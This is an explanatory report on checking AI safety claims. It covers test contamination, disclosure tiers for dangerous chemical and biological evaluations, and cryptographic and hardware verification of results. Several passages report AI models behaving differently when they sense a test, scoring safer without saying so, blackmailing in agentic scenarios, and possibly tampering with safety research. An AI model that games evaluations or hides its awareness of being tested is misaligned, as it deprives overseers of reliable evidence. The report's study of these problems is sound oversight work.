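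Without a marker, contamination is much harder to detect. A detector's score is how often it ranks a question the model has seen above one it hasn't, so guessing scores 50%. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that scored 54.0% for questions that appeared once in the training data and 51.9% for those that appeared twice. Further training can also hide the evidence. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on test questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. After 156 steps, three kinds of detector averaged between 47% and 55%. One that compared the model with a reference model still scored 88% after 64 steps, but outsiders seldom have a suitable reference for a closed model.

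A negative result from most of these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. A positive result is more useful, provided the detector rarely raises false alarms.

### When the published test is about safety

Contamination also affects safety tests, including tests of commercial filters that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper on testing one such filter, says that popular public test sets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a large pretrained model. A high score may partly reflect memorization, so the paper describes plans for further tests on attacks invented after the models' training ended.

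Safety scenarios pose a further problem because a model can learn from them what a test looks like, even if it doesn't memorise any answers. Anthropic published a set of scenarios in which a model, acting as a company's agent, has the chance to blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death. Anyone can now run them with a single command using *Agentic Misalignment* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests. *From 8B to Frontier*, a follow-up study, reports about 7,000 responses from 22 models, with 100 runs for each condition. Outsiders could not have done this with private scenarios. But descriptions of the scenarios are now all over the web, where developers gather training data for their next models.

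The most direct evidence of harm comes from a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, summarised in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They trained models on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests but never mentioned being tested, so someone searching their reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would have found nothing wrong.

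That experiment used training documents written for the purpose. A few articles among trillions of words of ordinary training data might have a much weaker effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff also found that adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. This doesn't contradict Deckenbach's result, because the models in that experiment changed their behaviour without making such remarks.

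Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes models that reasoned that a scenario was fictional and then took the harmful action. A model that has read about the blackmail scenario might refuse because it recognises the test, or blackmail someone because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Either result would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a real company.

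*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raises a different concern, that writing about misbehaving AI may make later models more likely to misbehave. A published scenario could then affect how safe a model is outside tests as well, whereas a model that has only learned to recognise tests may be as dangerous as before.

Developers could measure the effect of publishing test scenarios by writing a large set, releasing a random half and testing models trained before and after publication. Suppose the older model takes the harmful action in 20% of scenarios in both halves, while the newer one does so in 5% of the published scenarios and 15% of the private ones. The newer model improved by 15 points on the published half and 5 on the private half, so publication probably accounts for about 10 points. The effect could be larger if, as Deckenbach's experiment suggests, models learn how tests are designed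 in general, because that knowledge would also improve their results on the private half.

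## Withholding dangerous details while keeping scrutiny

A developer may keep test questions private because publishing them would spoil the test. Publishing questions about biological weapons could also teach readers something dangerous. Outsiders may still be able to scrutinize the developer's claims when questions are withheld, but how much they can check depends on what the developer withholds, why, and who else can see it.

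### Five reasons for secrecy

Each reason for secrecy applies to different artifacts and lasts for a different length of time.

| Reason | What needs protection | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content could help someone cause harm | Dangerous questions, full answers, methods that drew the answers out | Everyone except vetted specialists | Possibly for good |
| The details could help someone evade a safeguard | Filter rules, monitoring set-ups, working jailbreaks | People attacking the product | Until the developer fixes or replaces the safeguard |
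| The material contains personal data | Real users' conversations, names of raters | Anyone without a lawful reason to see it | As long as someone could identify the people |
| The material is a trade secret | Training methods, internal tools | Competitors | Until competitors know it or it loses its value |
| The result is embarrassing | Nothing | Nobody | No time at all |

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework to one model, sorts its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of skills with both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests of tasks that lead directly to harmful agents. Sorting tests this way lets a developer publish the public questions without exposing the rest.

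*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for safety measures. Describing how a company trains its model to behave well generally won't reveal a specific weakness, but describing a particular filter or monitoring system might. Frost published substitute filter rules instead of the real ones for this reason.

Companies can protect trade secrets while still letting some outsiders check them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests non-disclosure agreements, court orders that limit who sees the evidence, and patents or copyright for some parts of a system. It also describes phased disclosure, in which a company reveals more detail only if its first disclosures look doubtful. For a refusal rate, the company might first release the grading rules and totals, and show an auditor the individual answers if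 the totals didn't add up.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a developer is withholding details to avoid embarrassment, because the developer can always give another reason. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* warns that companies may be reluctant to release information that points to weak safety practices. Outsiders can test the stated reason by asking the developer to show the material to a qualified reviewer who has promised confidentiality. If the developer refuses, the risk of public misuse can't be its only reason for withholding the material.

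There is a strong case for keeping truly dangerous material private. A good test of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons concentrates on the steps where most people would fail, and specialists write and check the answers. Publishing the whole test would give readers an expert guide to those steps. Nobody can recall the material once it is online, and one malicious reader is enough to cause serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people download it and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it that way. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. If only seven reviewers see it, each with the same chance, the risk is 0.007%. The seven may also find most of the faults that 10,000 readers would, since few people can judge the answers.

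The argument for withholding dangerous details applies to an evaluation's questions, answers and some of its methods. It seldom applies to the number of questions, the threshold, the grader's error rate or the hours testers spent, and readers need all of these to judge the result.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues would have authors of NeurIPS papers choose a tier for each safety claim. The choice depends on two questions.

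The first step is to decide whether releasing the artifacts would materially raise the risk of misuse or cause security, privacy or legal problems. If it wouldn't, the claim belongs in the public tier, which means releasing the prompts, code, grading rules, data, model identifier and instructions for a rerun. Readers can then give the claim as much weight as an ordinary experimental result.

A confidential panel may be able to examine artifacts that can't be released publicly. In this controlled tier, five to seven reviewers work in a secure environment run by an outside host, such as a national AI safety institute with expertise in the subject. The reviewers may not keep copies, and the host logs their access. The public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for the redactions, and a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence is adequate. The claim then counts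 as strong but qualified. One reviewer can replace the panel if the material is confidential but harmless, such as a company's proprietary test software.

If even a confidential review is impossible, the claim goes in the restricted tier. The authors state the claim, explain why neither other tier would work, and weaken the wording to match what they can support. They can't use restricted evidence to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. If a paper's main result depends on such evidence, the conference would not accept it as an empirical safety paper.

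The restricted tier would sometimes penalise honest authors. A developer might have excellent evidence that its model is safe and a good reason not to show that evidence to anyone. But readers cannot tell that developer from one with poor evidence, so it is reasonable to ask both to claim less.

### A worked example

The three claims in the made-up Frontier-7B inventory each fall into a different tier. The main claim is that the model doesn't exceed a threshold for "medium uplift", meaning moderate added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evaluation used 2,400 private prompts, so this claim goes to the confidential panel.

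The panel receives all the prompts and their sources, the grading instructions, the reasons for the threshold, the score for every prompt, a hash of the model and a way to run it. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The threshold calculation leaves out grader error, the evaluation didn't test the model as an agent, and it didn't check whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

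The panel reported that the grader disagreed with human graders on 8% of 200 prompts. The public could learn this only from the review, because the authors said in their scope statement that they had not estimated the grader's error rate. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 13%, and the grader may have misjudged between 120 and 300 of the 2,400 answers. The example doesn't give the model's score or the threshold, so readers can't tell whether that many errors would change the conclusion. The panel could have published the gap between the score and the threshold without revealing any prompts.

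The second claim, that refusals rose from 71% to 94%, concerns public prompts, so an outsider with access to both versions of the model could check it by rerunning the prompts. Confirming it would not support the threshold claim, because the authors relaxed the model's refusals for the threshold test. For the same reason, that test can't show that refusal training brought the model below the threshold, as the invented paper's title claims. The panel's published excerpt doesn't mention this problem, though a reader can find it from the public text alone.

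The third claim, about the 90 days of monitoring, is in the restricted tier, so it serves only as context. A dangerous model could have the same record if few people had tried to misuse it or if the monitoring had missed those who did.

### A public log of what is missing

Navaie proposes a four-level ladder for releasing research. At the public level, authors release everything they legally can. At the next level, they remove dangerous prompts, weights or attack details. At the controlled level, they share sensitive artifacts with vetted outsiders. At the delayed level, they announce that they are withholding something, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

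Authors who withhold material can get full marks for transparency only if they list what they withheld, justify each restriction, explain how to apply for access, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. For the 94% claim, an entry might read: "We withheld 60 of the 400 prompts because they describe steps in making a toxic agent. Qualified researchers can apply to the national AI safety institute for access. We will review this decision in September 2027."

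Even this short entry helps an outsider check the developer's claim without seeing any dangerous text. The developer reported 376 refusals out of 400. Suppose it publishes the model's answers to the 340 prompts it did not withhold, and a reader counts 330 refusals among them. The other 46 refusals must have come from the 60 withheld prompts, so the model refused 97% of the public prompts but only 77% of the most dangerous ones.

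Navaie would also have a committee approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access could prevent it, which level applies and when to review the decision. Its members' names would be public. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a second committee would decide the challenge. At least half of that committee's members would be new to the case.

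The lead researcher has an obvious interest in the result. Companies could also replace the outside expert with their own safety team where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, although safety claims would still need a named external reviewer. Despite these weaknesses, the review date and the right to appeal fill a gap in the three tiers, which would let a panel approve secrecy once and never revisit it. The three tiers are more explicit about what an author loses by withholding evidence. Navaie has a general rule that claims must match their evidence but doesn't set a maximum claim strength for each level of the ladder.

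### What a report on chemical and biological tests should contain

Most of what readers need to know about a dangerous test is not itself dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organisations. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

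- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test concerns, which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how their writers checked them, and how people or models graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
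- **Performance:** scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how human experts did on the same test, or another suitable comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 normally apply to a single test. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

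STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details in two ways. The first is redaction. In one sample question, the redaction removes the pathogen and the trait to be changed, but readers can still see that the question calls for a detailed laboratory plan and is slightly harder than the typical question on the test. The second is attestation, in which the developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The developer then loses no points for leaving the details out.

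A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test, because the criteria cover only the quality of reporting. They also don't cover red-teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps people, and both often matter for claims about weapons.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria when each criterion was judged by its best example in any report. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete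 conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. The team reduced the risk of bias by discussing every score together and inviting the companies to object. The scores cover three of the most detailed reports of that period, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower. They are also little help in judging current practice, and nobody seems to have published a STREAM score for any 2026 system card.

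Small omissions greatly changed what readers could conclude. OpenAI asked o3 and the earlier o1 to pick one correct answer on a virology test and reported that both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead of them on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

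OpenAI could have explained the possible effect of the answer format, and Google could have included the expert scores, without helping anyone make a weapon. Much of the gap between these reports and the standard therefore has little to do with withholding dangerous information. Fear of misuse better explains the missing example questions, but Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI had already published redacted ones in 2024.

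Some 2026 reports include the kind of detail STREAM requires. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its testers ran every automated biology benchmark three times, allowed up to 65,536 tokens per model call, and on some tests counted refusals separately from wrong answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 56.2% (± 0.5%) on questions about molecular biology, over at least ten runs and with no refusals. The model beat every human expert who took the test. Only Claude Opus 4 scored higher, but it refused more than half the questions, and its score covers only the ones it answered. Without the refusal figures, readers would have ranked the two models wrongly or read too much into the comparison.

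### The Claude Mythos Preview documents

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 is an example of partial disclosure. Besides the system card, Anthropic published a risk update on whether the model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, such as by altering safety research results.

Anthropic removed some text from the public update but said that its internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees could read it, and that some external reviewers would be able to as well. It planned to ask all these reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives insiders and selected outsiders a chance to object to unnecessary secrecy, but the public benefits only if Anthropic acts on their objections or publishes them.

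The UK's AI Security Institute could test the model, but the public could only read the documents, because Anthropic had at first released the model only to a small group of outside partners.

Both documents soon needed corrections. The April 8 entry in the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company removed a quotation that was attributed to Mythos Preview but came from Claude Opus 4.6. The company also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of that group's report. Readers don't have to rely on a developer's summary if the evaluator publishes its own account, as SecureBio did in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

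Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after release to clarify that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the first version could have put too much trust in the monitoring. The change log doesn't record whether a reviewer noticed the problem. An outsider can't find this sort of error without access to the tests, but a confidential reviewer with the test records should catch it before publication.

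Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of changed risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this discussion came late because partners had access well before April 7. The argument depends on whether early access for partners counts as a release. The post makes a good case that it does by quoting Anthropic's own risk update, in which the company wrote that it had "released" the model to a small outside group.

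Anthropic also varies in how much it discloses about what it redacts. The contents list of an earlier Anthropic risk report includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can see that an appendix is missing and that it takes up no more than a page in the published version, but the list doesn't give its subject. Navaie's rules would require a public log to include at least the category of material and a date for reconsidering the redaction. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form too.

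Confidential review becomes more valuable as models approach a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A small error in grading or elicitation could have changed that judgement, whereas readers can tolerate a fair amount of missing detail when a model is far below a threshold.

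### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all combine a duty or commitment to publish with permission to redact.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter give regulators a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce that risk, but the summary may leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

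California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. As *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* explains, the framework must cover how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they review those measures before deploying a model. The law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

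New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 required developers to publish a safety protocol and let them redact it for reasons including public safety, trade secrets and privacy. State officials could request a much fuller copy. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the final rules on redaction may differ.

California's rule comes closest to Navaie's log, since it requires a description and a reason. It doesn't set a date for reconsidering a redaction or give outside researchers a way to apply for access. None of the three appears to require a developer to weaken a claim whose evidence it has withheld, although California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

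### Would stricter rules backfire?

Companies might respond to a demanding conference by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and already combine public reports, redactions and private access. That may persuade a company to submit a research paper, but most claims that justify releases appear in system cards, which no conference reviews. If NeurIPS restricted a company's threshold claim, the company could still publish the stronger version on its own website. The proposal would make conference papers more reliable, but it would affect system cards only if regulators or customers began to ask for the same labels.

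Fear of legal liability could also discourage companies from disclosing risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested protecting developers who report risks early. They also favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Legal protection would encourage honest reports of bad news, but it would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

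Reviewers may be too close to the companies they check, because few people have the necessary expertise. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude academics who have received funding from a leading AI company in the past 24 months, and anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years. The main text limits the panel to academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also admits evaluation organisations that don't get most of their money from any single leading AI company. This leaves a gap, because an organisation that received 45% of its income from each of two such companies would qualify.

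The two proposals also differ on naming reviewers. Navaie would publish committee members' names to put their reputations at stake. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have panel members sign by role, and would hide the authors' identity from them to preserve anonymous review. Hiding the authors' identity may not work well, since few companies can build the most capable models and reviewers may recognise the company from the tests. Naming the reviewers after publication would make them more accountable without affecting the anonymity of the review.

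Time could be a bigger problem than bias. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each submission. One reviewer spending a minute on each of Frontier-7B's 2,400 prompts and answers would need 40 hours. The panel would therefore have to examine a random sample and should give the sample's size in its public statement.

Outsiders learn little from even a good review if they can't read the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four options for reporting on reviews inside companies, from silence to a detailed public report. It also considers a clause that would let a developer block the findings but not the announcement of the review's purpose and dates. If a developer blocked the findings, readers would still know that a review had taken place, and the missing findings would give them a reason to trust the company's claim less.

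Authors might also choose more secrecy than they need. They have little reason to choose the restricted tier, because they would have to give up the claim. The controlled tier is more tempting, since they can keep the prompts private and still make a strong claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the panel move a submission to the public tier if the material wasn't sensitive enough, and would reject papers that requested confidential review in bad faith. In its pilot year, the panel could review at most five papers per cycle, so a few unnecessary requests could take places needed for dangerous tests. Navaie's proposal to check a random selection of claims would help, because authors who exaggerated the danger of their material might be caught even when the panel was full.

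## Proving a result without releasing the model or the test

When a confidential panel reviews a dangerous test, everyone else has to trust the panel. Cryptography and special processors can replace some of that trust with checks that anyone can run, while keeping the developer's model weights and the tester's questions private. These tools can show that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the questions were worth asking.

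### Committing to hidden material

The simplest tool is a commitment. Suppose a developer wants to keep its 400 harmful prompts secret until 2028 but assure readers that it won't swap them in the meantime. It picks a random value r, puts it in front of the file of prompts m, and publishes the hash of the two together:

c = H(r ‖ m).

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. In 2028 the developer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. The developer can't swap the prompts, because that would require finding a different r and m with the same hash.

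The random value r keeps m secret. An ordinary file hash hides a file only if nobody can guess its contents. If the developer used a plain hash to commit to its number of refusals out of 400, a reader could hash every number from 0 to 400 and find the match. If r is 32 random bytes, the reader would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The developer also has to state the length of r in advance. Otherwise it could commit to r = 7 and m = 376, which join to make 7376, and later claim that r was 73 and m was 76.

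A hash tree lets the developer reveal some prompts while keeping the rest hidden. The developer commits to each prompt separately, hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that final hash. The developer can then show that a prompt was in the set by revealing the prompt, its random value and at most nine other hashes. Suppose 40 of the 400 prompts are so crude that any model would refuse them. If a reviewer picks 40 prompts at random after the final hash is published, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will be crude.

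Like an ordinary file hash, a commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the test. The developer could also commit to several versions and reveal only the most flattering one, or refuse to reveal anything. Commitments are most useful for fixing choices before a test. If a developer commits to its danger threshold in March and tests the model in April, it can't raise the threshold after seeing the score.

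### Running the test in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran. It encrypts the memory it uses, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what is inside. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using enclaves for safety benchmarks and describes a prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. An audit of this kind could work as follows:

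1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program, and the enclave loads it.
2. The processor hashes the loaded program and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature and the hash.
3. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt both.
4. The program runs the test, and the enclave signs the result along with the hashes of the program, weights and questions.
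5. The two sides publish the signed record in a public registry.

A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the program's source code is public, the reader can also compile it and see whether its hash matches the signed one. The signed record is stronger evidence than a commitment because it connects the result to a program that ran.

The reader still has to trust the manufacturer, the test program and anyone with physical access to the machine. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's security guarantees for the H100, a chip widely used for AI, exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the machines, because the developer then has both physical access and a reason to cheat.

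In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class, meaning that Google couldn't see the test questions and the testers couldn't see the model's weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model whose size Google has not disclosed. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the approval and running of the test code.

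This setup avoids the main weakness of semi-private tests, that the company could save the questions. In the pilot, the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered Google's enclave, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run. The enclave could therefore authenticate the answers but not the grades, so outsiders have to trust AVERI's grading.

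Enclaves are practical for large models because they add little to the running time. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates enclaves as having low overhead but allowing only limited checking, while it rates zero-knowledge proofs as having moderate to high overhead and allowing strong checking. Companies also have security reasons to adopt such hardware. Anthropic describes similar tools as a way to protect its model weights from theft and its users' data from exposure.

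### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation as stated, without revealing its secret inputs. The reader doesn't have to trust any hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to publish test results for models with private weights. Applied to the refusal test, their method has five steps:

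1. **Commit to the weights.** The developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic equations and publishes a hash of the weights. This step also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. **Run the test.** The developer runs the 400 prompts in the ordinary way and saves the answers.
3. **Prove each answer.** For every token of every answer, the developer generates a proof that the committed weights produced that token from the text before it.
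4. **Publish the score.** The developer can release the answers with their proofs, so that readers can work out the score themselves. Or it can make one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score.
5. **Answer challenges.** A customer who later doubts that an answer came from the tested model can ask the developer to prove it. If the developer can't produce a proof with the same weight hash, it fails the challenge.

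Step 4 is harder for a refusal test than for a multiple-choice test. Publishing the model's answers would release any harmful ones. If the developer hides the answers, the proof also has to cover the grading, including the grader's computation if the grader is a language model.

Readers can trust a proof without seeing the weights because of a property of polynomials. In a simplified version, the prover combines the equations for the whole computation into one polynomial, which equals zero everywhere if every step is correct. If any step is wrong, the polynomial can equal zero at no more than d points, where d is its degree. The prover must commit to the computation before learning which random point the reader will check. There are vastly more possible points than d, so a false computation has almost no chance of passing. In practice, a hash of the prover's earlier messages determines the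 point, so the reader doesn't have to take part while the prover builds the proof. Random masking values prevent the numbers in the proof from revealing the weights.

The test questions can stay private too. South and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of a secret test and prove a model's scores on it. They concede that such a score means nothing on its own, because readers don't know what the test contains. Scores could still show that a new model did better than an old one on the same hidden questions, and a single score could be meaningful if a regulator had written the test.

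### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

In 2024 these proofs were far too slow for language models in practical use. The largest language model South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219 GB proving key. At that speed, proving 400 answers of 100 tokens each would take about three and a half years on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

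Other systems soon handled much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Polyhedra (2025), a company that develops proof software, claimed about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a single processor core.

The largest language model with published proving times appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and its collaborators proved the model's output with FlashProve, a research prototype they released in November 2026. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or 9 milliseconds per token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*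 (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, or about 51 seconds per token, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Maverick may not hold the record, because *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and some DeepSeek models are larger than Maverick. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but noze found in August 2026 that Attestable had published nothing that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks.

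Sable, another system from November 2026, proves smaller models but covers more of each answer. Solberg (2026) describes it in *Sable* and compares it with FlashProve. Solberg works at MoonMath.ai, which developed Sable, so the comparison is not neutral.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time per token | About 9 milliseconds | About 23 milliseconds |
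| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| What the proof covers | By default, one output token | The whole reply, including random sampling |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

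The two overhead ratios use different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with MoonMath's own software for running the same version of the model. Sable's ratio is about 90 when the baseline is a faster standard system.

With FlashProve, an evaluator could now produce proofs for a whole refusal test. If each of the 400 prompts, together with its answer, fitted into 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take about an hour on one H100, after a one-time setup of about 39 minutes. They would fill 7.5 GB, and a reader with an ordinary computer could check them all in a little over two hours.

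FlashProve's default setting would not be enough for this, because it checks only the single token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that it made no measurable difference to speed. But this setting gives weaker assurance, because it accepts some tokens that the model did not rank highest. FlashProve also can't detect that someone has cut off a reply, because, according to Solberg, what remains passes as a shorter reply. If a model refused at first and then gave harmful instructions, a dishonest developer could keep only the refusal.

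Sable proves where a reply ends, but each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them entirely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from public weights to confirm which model a proof refers to.

Both systems also change the model by using exact whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding differences of ordinary inference. On a standard text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same token first at only 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's version of Maverick at every position. A proven refusal rate therefore applies only to the whole-number version. If customers use the original, someone has to test whether it refuses as often.

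The proof software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol and build a slow reference verifier. But the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the code that people run all match.

Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation with a hash tree and then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on the Llama 2 model that took zkLLM 388 seconds. One check may miss a false computation, but more checks make detection more likely. If each had a 1% chance of exposing a cheat, 300 independent checks would have a 95% chance. The method reveals some weights each time, so it doesn't fully protect a private model.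 *AViD Workshop 2026* describes another approach, recomputation, in which someone else repeats the computation and compares the results. If the weights are private, that person needs privileged access.

### Escrow and scheduled release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proposal from August 2026 would let outsiders check the evidence from a model's release tests in three steps.

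First, the developer would include a hash in the name of every deployed snapshot and run the model on software that always gives the same output for the same input. Both are technically possible, since such software exists and developers can already hash their weights. But leading companies' hosted models generally still have ordinary names. FlashProve would also need a published fingerprint for each model, and neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. A hash in a name also doesn't show which model produced an answer unless an enclave or a proof connects the hash to that answer.

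Second, the developer would run the system-card tests inside an enclave, which would sign a record containing the full transcripts and hashes of the inputs. The Gemini pilot did something close to this for two sets of prompts on one lightweight model. Running the tests for a full system card this way would be much harder, since they may involve agents that browse the web and people who spend weeks looking for jailbreaks. The enclave also can't record tests run elsewhere, so a developer could run the tests privately first and record only a good run.

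Third, the developer would place a copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a hash that matches the published one, and commit to a condition for releasing it. The condition might be that public models had overtaken the escrowed model on every risk the developer tracks. After the release, anyone could check the hash and replay the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model had produced particular outputs.

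Escrow would prevent a developer from refusing to reveal the material if the result became embarrassing, which an ordinary commitment can't do. No leading developer appears to have made such an arrangement. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models, but it keeps them itself. Someone would also have to decide when the release condition had been met, and a mistake would be permanent. The escrow store would be an attractive target for thieves. Even if everything worked, outsiders might not discover a false claim until years after the model had been released on the basis of it. The main benefit would be deterrence, since a developer that faked its results would know that others could eventually rerun the evaluation.

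### Valid proofs and misleading claims

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that technical verification can undermine accountability. To make a governance problem provable, researchers have to turn it into a computation, and Paris and colleagues say the field does this using unexamined shared assumptions. In their view, the resulting fallacies leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process too much.

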